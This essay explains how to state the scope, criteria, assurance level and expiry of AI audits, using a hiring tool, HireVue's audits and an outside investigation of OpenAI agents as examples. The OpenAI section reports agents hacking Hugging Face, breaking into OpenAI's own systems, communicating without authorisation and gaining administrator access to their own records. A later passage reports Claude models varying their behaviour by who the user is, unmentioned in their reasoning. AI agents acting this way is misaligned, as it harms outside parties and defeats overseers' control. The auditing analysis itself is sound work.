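| Period | From January to March, the server logs contained no applicants' names | In April an engineer switched on detailed logging, and names appeared |
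| Population | The impact ratio is 0.92 for office jobs | It is 0.70 for driving jobs |
| Criteria | The tool satisfies the four-fifths rule | It rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men |
| Questions asked | Outsiders could not tell whose applications were in the training data | The vendor's staff can read every application, which nobody asked about |

The last two dimensions, the question and the criterion, are easy to confuse. For example, an auditor might ask how often the tool selects women, then judge the answer by whether that rate is at least four-fifths of the rate for men.

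Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a system or company, such as a model on its own, and drawing a conclusion about the whole. No audit can examine everything, so a narrow scope is acceptable as long as the stated conclusion includes its limits.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report, describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Strictly speaking, it was not an audit, because they answered questions instead of judging OpenAI against criteria.

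| Term | Details |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits; the original plan was two days |
| Dates in scope | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July; nearly all the data come from 7 July or later |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, over 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | None, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free computing credits |
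| Publication | The researchers could describe the general scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part and whether OpenAI had deployed them; what instructions the agents received; what the agents did, and in what order; how they reasoned; whether they hid their actions; whether they worked together; and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh.

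The agreement excluded:

- agents' unauthorised communication during training, which had gone on since May
- agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- whether the agents had attacked anyone besides Hugging Face
- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it
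- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs
- the accuracy of OpenAI's own report, which the researchers did not see before publication.

Some of what was left out may matter more than what the researchers examined. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the break-in at OpenAI itself the more concerning incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also understates the limits, giving the period as 7 to 13 July, which fits the data better than it fits the agreement.

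### What the researchers could not check

At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample like that can show how agents attacked Hugging Face, but not how many stayed out of the attack. After the researchers pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this set, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week they studied. They relied on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, though they saw no sign that it had.

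Outside researchers could not query the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Without the model, nobody could rerun the test with different instructions to see what would change.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

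Timing also limited the evidence. OpenAI collected the message records on 20 July, a week after the period in scope ended, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to the cluster that held them. The researchers think it unlikely that agents had altered the records.

### Whether to accept such terms

The main objection to these terms is that OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence and could redact the result, yet still got credit for inviting outsiders. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the researchers' private report contained over a hundred. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

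When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, the scope was "intentionally narrow". OpenAI provided guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and METR had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval.

The defence of the limited scope is that there would probably have been no outside report otherwise. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to make so much detail public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found OpenAI's own account disappointing and the outside one far more revealing. The researchers also gained access by asking for it, since the second and third visits were meant to fill gaps they had identified.

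On balance, the researchers were right to accept, mostly because of what they found. A narrow scope doesn't weaken the evidence for a confirmed problem, but it greatly weakens any reassurance from finding none. If they had found nothing in the same six days, OpenAI could have advertised a clean result that left out its own security breach. Researchers who expect to reassure the public should therefore demand a wider scope than those who expect to expose a fault. Since nobody knows the result in advance, the safest minimum is the right to publish the terms and exclusions, which these researchers had.

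OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

### How HireVue presented a narrow audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and computer games. In 2020, after criticism that its algorithms were biased, it brought in the auditing firm ORCAA. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) covers only one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It concludes that these "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

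HireVue (2021) quoted that sentence accurately in a press release and mentioned the early-career assessment. But it called the assessment "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case because such cases are more informative.

ORCAA also stated that this was "not a comprehensive audit". It did not examine custom assessments, which HireVue built to predict outcomes that a client chose, such as sales. It accepted HireVue's word on which improvements were complete and on data security, which was outside ORCAA's expertise. HireVue often had no data on applicants' religion or disability, and it had not yet compared regional accents.

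The finding also had little relevance to most of HireVue's customers. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), only about 20% of them used the predictive scoring, while the rest had people review the videos.

A second audit, described in *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (Landers, 2021), used different criteria. It compared HireVue's methods with best practice in industrial-organisational psychology, the study of people at work. An assessment could predict job performance well enough to satisfy a psychologist and still select one group much less often than another. Two audits with different criteria could therefore correctly reach different verdicts on the same software.

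Engler (2021) wrote that the ORCAA audit had "supposedly exonerated" HireVue's algorithms. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) asked whether such audits reduce bias or are "simply good PR". The ORCAA audit may have both reduced some bias and served as PR. It prompted an analysis of the roughly 5% of videos that the software passed to human reviewers instead of scoring. Minority applicants' videos were passed on more often, mainly because these applicants more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring short answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in how often each group went to a human but doesn't show that the new scores were fair.

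### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how thoroughly the auditor examined what was in scope. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Their estimates of the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
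| 2: moderate | Months; some access to model internals, records and staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
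| 4: very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. By level 4, the auditor assumes the company might be cheating and has plenty of money to do it. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, and guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

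A weakness of the scale is that each higher level both checks claims more thoroughly and covers more of the company. The OpenAI investigation fits it badly because six days is short even for level 1, but the researchers saw internal records of an incident, which the scale lists under level 2. An employer buying the hiring tool might want very strong evidence on one point, such as whether managers marked women down, and have no interest in the vendor's other products. The employer would need to know the scope and the level separately.

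The prices are also far too high for most hiring tools. But auditors doing a cheap audit can still list what it could not have detected.

### When a finding expires

An audit finding describes a system at one time, and vendors keep changing their systems. Suppose the hiring tool's vendor updates it every month, and each update has a 5% chance of undoing the audited result. If the updates are independent and never repair earlier damage, the chance that the result still holds a year later, when the next annual audit is due, is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

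Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse or drop to a lower level automatically after a material change in the conditions it depends on, such as the model version or safety settings. They would time checks according to how quickly each thing changes. An auditor might review a company's governance once or twice a year, review a model after each release or serious incident, and monitor its everyday behaviour automatically. They concede that nobody has agreed on which changes are material.

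Alternatively, a company can specify in advance which later versions a finding should cover. METR reviewed a 2025 risk report in which Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope. For the hiring tool, a bias finding might cover any version whose scores on 5,000 reference applications are within 2 points of the audited version's. That rule would catch a large change in ordinary scoring but could miss a new vulnerability to hidden instructions.

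### Whether users resemble the testers

The people who use a system may behave differently from the people who test it. The UK's AISI asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% asked directly, although earlier tests had relied almost entirely on direct questions such as "Are you a robot?" When AISI tested 23 text and speech models, the wording and context of the question mattered more than which model answered.

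Suppose a chatbot admits to being an AI in 95% of cases when people ask directly and 50% when they ask in other ways. A test with only direct questions gives a result of 95%. With AISI's mix of questions, the rate in use would be

0.31 × 95% + 0.69 × 50% = 64%.

An auditor can make this correction only after testing both kinds of question. Similarly, an auditor of the hiring tool can't reweight results for office workers to get a result for drivers if the sample contained no drivers.

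Transluce found that a model's behaviour may also depend on who seems to be asking. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests of Claude models with 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The models saw each user's email address and a short note about the user's work. Their tasks included predicting their own behaviour in a dilemma and answering borderline harmful requests.

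When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had predicted was on average only 1.4 percentage points lower than for ordinary users. But some individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from Emily Bender, who is also well known in AI. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

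Claude's written reasoning mentioned who the user was in under 1% of the trials the researchers checked, so an auditor cannot rely on that reasoning to reveal the effect of the user's identity. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests with invented names and companies may miss behaviour that depends on real people. An auditor of a language model should probably run some tests from ordinary customers' accounts and repeat a sample of those tests under other names.

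Audits can also make a system look worse than it is in use. Anthropic cautions that it deliberately looks for interesting failures when it searches for bad behaviour, so how often they appear in the search is only a rough guide to the model's behaviour in use. A failure matters more if a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and the model would behave the same way there.

### From "no problem found" to "no problem"

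A buyer who reads "we found no problem within the scope" can safely conclude that the tool has no problem only if the auditor would have noticed any problem within the scope, there are no problems outside it, the criteria cover everything the buyer would call a problem, and the tool behaves in use as it did in the audit.

The part outside the scope can matter more than the quality of the audit. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious fault within the scope and, independently, a 20% chance of one outside it. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. The auditor, who would detect a fault within the scope 80% of the time, finds none. The chance of a fault there falls to

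(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%,

but the chance of a fault anywhere falls only to about 22%. A perfect audit with the same scope would still leave 20%. This buyer would gain more from a wider audit than from a more careful one.

Faults in different parts of a tool may not be independent. If one careful team built the whole tool, a clean result for one part is some evidence about the rest. But it should not reassure anyone about the rest if the vendor chose the scope to avoid known faults.

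Extending an audit's result to untested cases is more reliable if the auditor chose the tested cases at random. Suppose an employer uses the tool for 200 kinds of job, and the auditor picks 20 at random and finds no problem in any. If the auditor's test reliably detects problems, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the 200 have one. To check the test's reliability, a colleague could secretly alter 50 ratings and count how many the auditor notices. Monitoring after launch can show whether the tool still behaves as it did in the audit. No test can show that the criteria are complete, because that depends on what the buyer considers a problem.

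### Scope statements for the three claims

An auditor can replace each broad claim with a statement that covers all six dimensions, lists the main exclusions and states when the finding expires. The following examples use invented results for version 3.2 of the hiring tool.

Instead of "the training data are free of systematic bias", the auditor could write:

> We drew 1,000 women's and 1,000 men's applications at random from the 100,000 the vendor used to train version 3.2. The applications date from 2019 to 2024 and come only from people who stated their sex. Experts rated them again without seeing the applicant's sex or the manager's rating. We asked whether managers had marked women down relative to the experts, and set 3 points out of 100 as the largest acceptable gap. The gap was 0.8 points (95% confidence interval: −1.0 to 2.6). The experts may share some of the managers' prejudices.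 We did not examine ethnicity, age or disability, people an earlier filter had removed, or the tool's decisions. This finding no longer applies if the vendor adds or changes any training records.

Instead of "the resilience tests were comprehensive":

> From 2 to 27 March 2026, three specialists spent 200 hours attacking version 3.1, including its PDF software. They posed as applicants and recruitment agencies, but also had access to the model's weights. The appendix lists the six classes of attack they tried and our reasons for choosing them. They counted any change of 10 points or more in a score as a success. Eleven attacks worked. After the vendor's repairs, we repeated every attack on version 3.2, and two still worked. We did not test languages other than English or attacks by the vendor's staff. This finding expires on 27 March 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or the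 PDF software, or if somebody publishes a new class of attack that applicants or agencies could use.

Instead of "privacy protections held during simulations":

> In April 2026 we tried to tell whose applications were in the training data of version 3.2, using only the tool's scores. We tested 1,000 applications from the training data and 1,000 that the vendor had set aside at random before training. By our criterion, the tool would pass if the attack identified no more than 3% of the training applications while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The attack identified 1.4% (95% confidence interval: 0.8% to 2.3%). A stronger attack might identify more. We did not try to extract text, test people with unusual records separately, or examine the vendor's logs, databases and staff access. This finding will no longer apply once the vendor retrains the model.
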